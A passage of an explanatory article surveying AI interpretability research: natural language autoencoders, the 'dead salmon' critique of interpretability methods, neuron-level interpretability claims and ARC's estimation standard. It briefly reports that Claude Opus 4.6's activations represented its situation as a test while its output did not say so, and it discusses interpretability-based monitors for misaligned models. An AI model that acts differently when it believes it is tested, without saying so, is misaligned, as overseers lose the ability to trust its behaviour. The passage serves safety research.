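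*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces one of the new tools, which translates a model's activations into ordinary language. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. ARC has no tool that works on a model as large as Claude Opus 4.6. Before that model's release, the autoencoder helped Anthropic find cases where the model's activations represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

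But training doesn't directly reward these descriptions for being faithful, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey says such tools already underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Christiano's concern about detection also applies, since developers can find a misaligned model without learning how to train an aligned one.

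Researchers also risk explaining things that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Similarly, several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against alternatives.

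ARC's standard guards against this problem in another way: however convincing an explanation sounds, it counts only if it yields an estimate at least as accurate as sampling would. But the standard gives little credit for partial understanding, even when that understanding would help someone investigate an incident today.

Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that many people misread the early evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, an idea called superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. He presents his argument as a working hypothesis, and thinks people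 can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found something similar in language models. They looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

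If these results hold up, ARC may be too pessimistic about how much people can understand. But the results don't meet ARC's standard, because knowing what a neuron represents is not enough to calculate how often the whole network will fail. ARC knew roughly what five of the 16 neurons in its 432-weight network did and still couldn't estimate the network's accuracy.

Christiano thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding of how models behave, and only a little into fundamentally new methods such as ARC's. The current balance is even more lopsided. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 people work full-time on adjusting models by optimising their outputs. ARC lists five researchers, so the field loses little by letting them try, even if Matolcsi is right about their chances.
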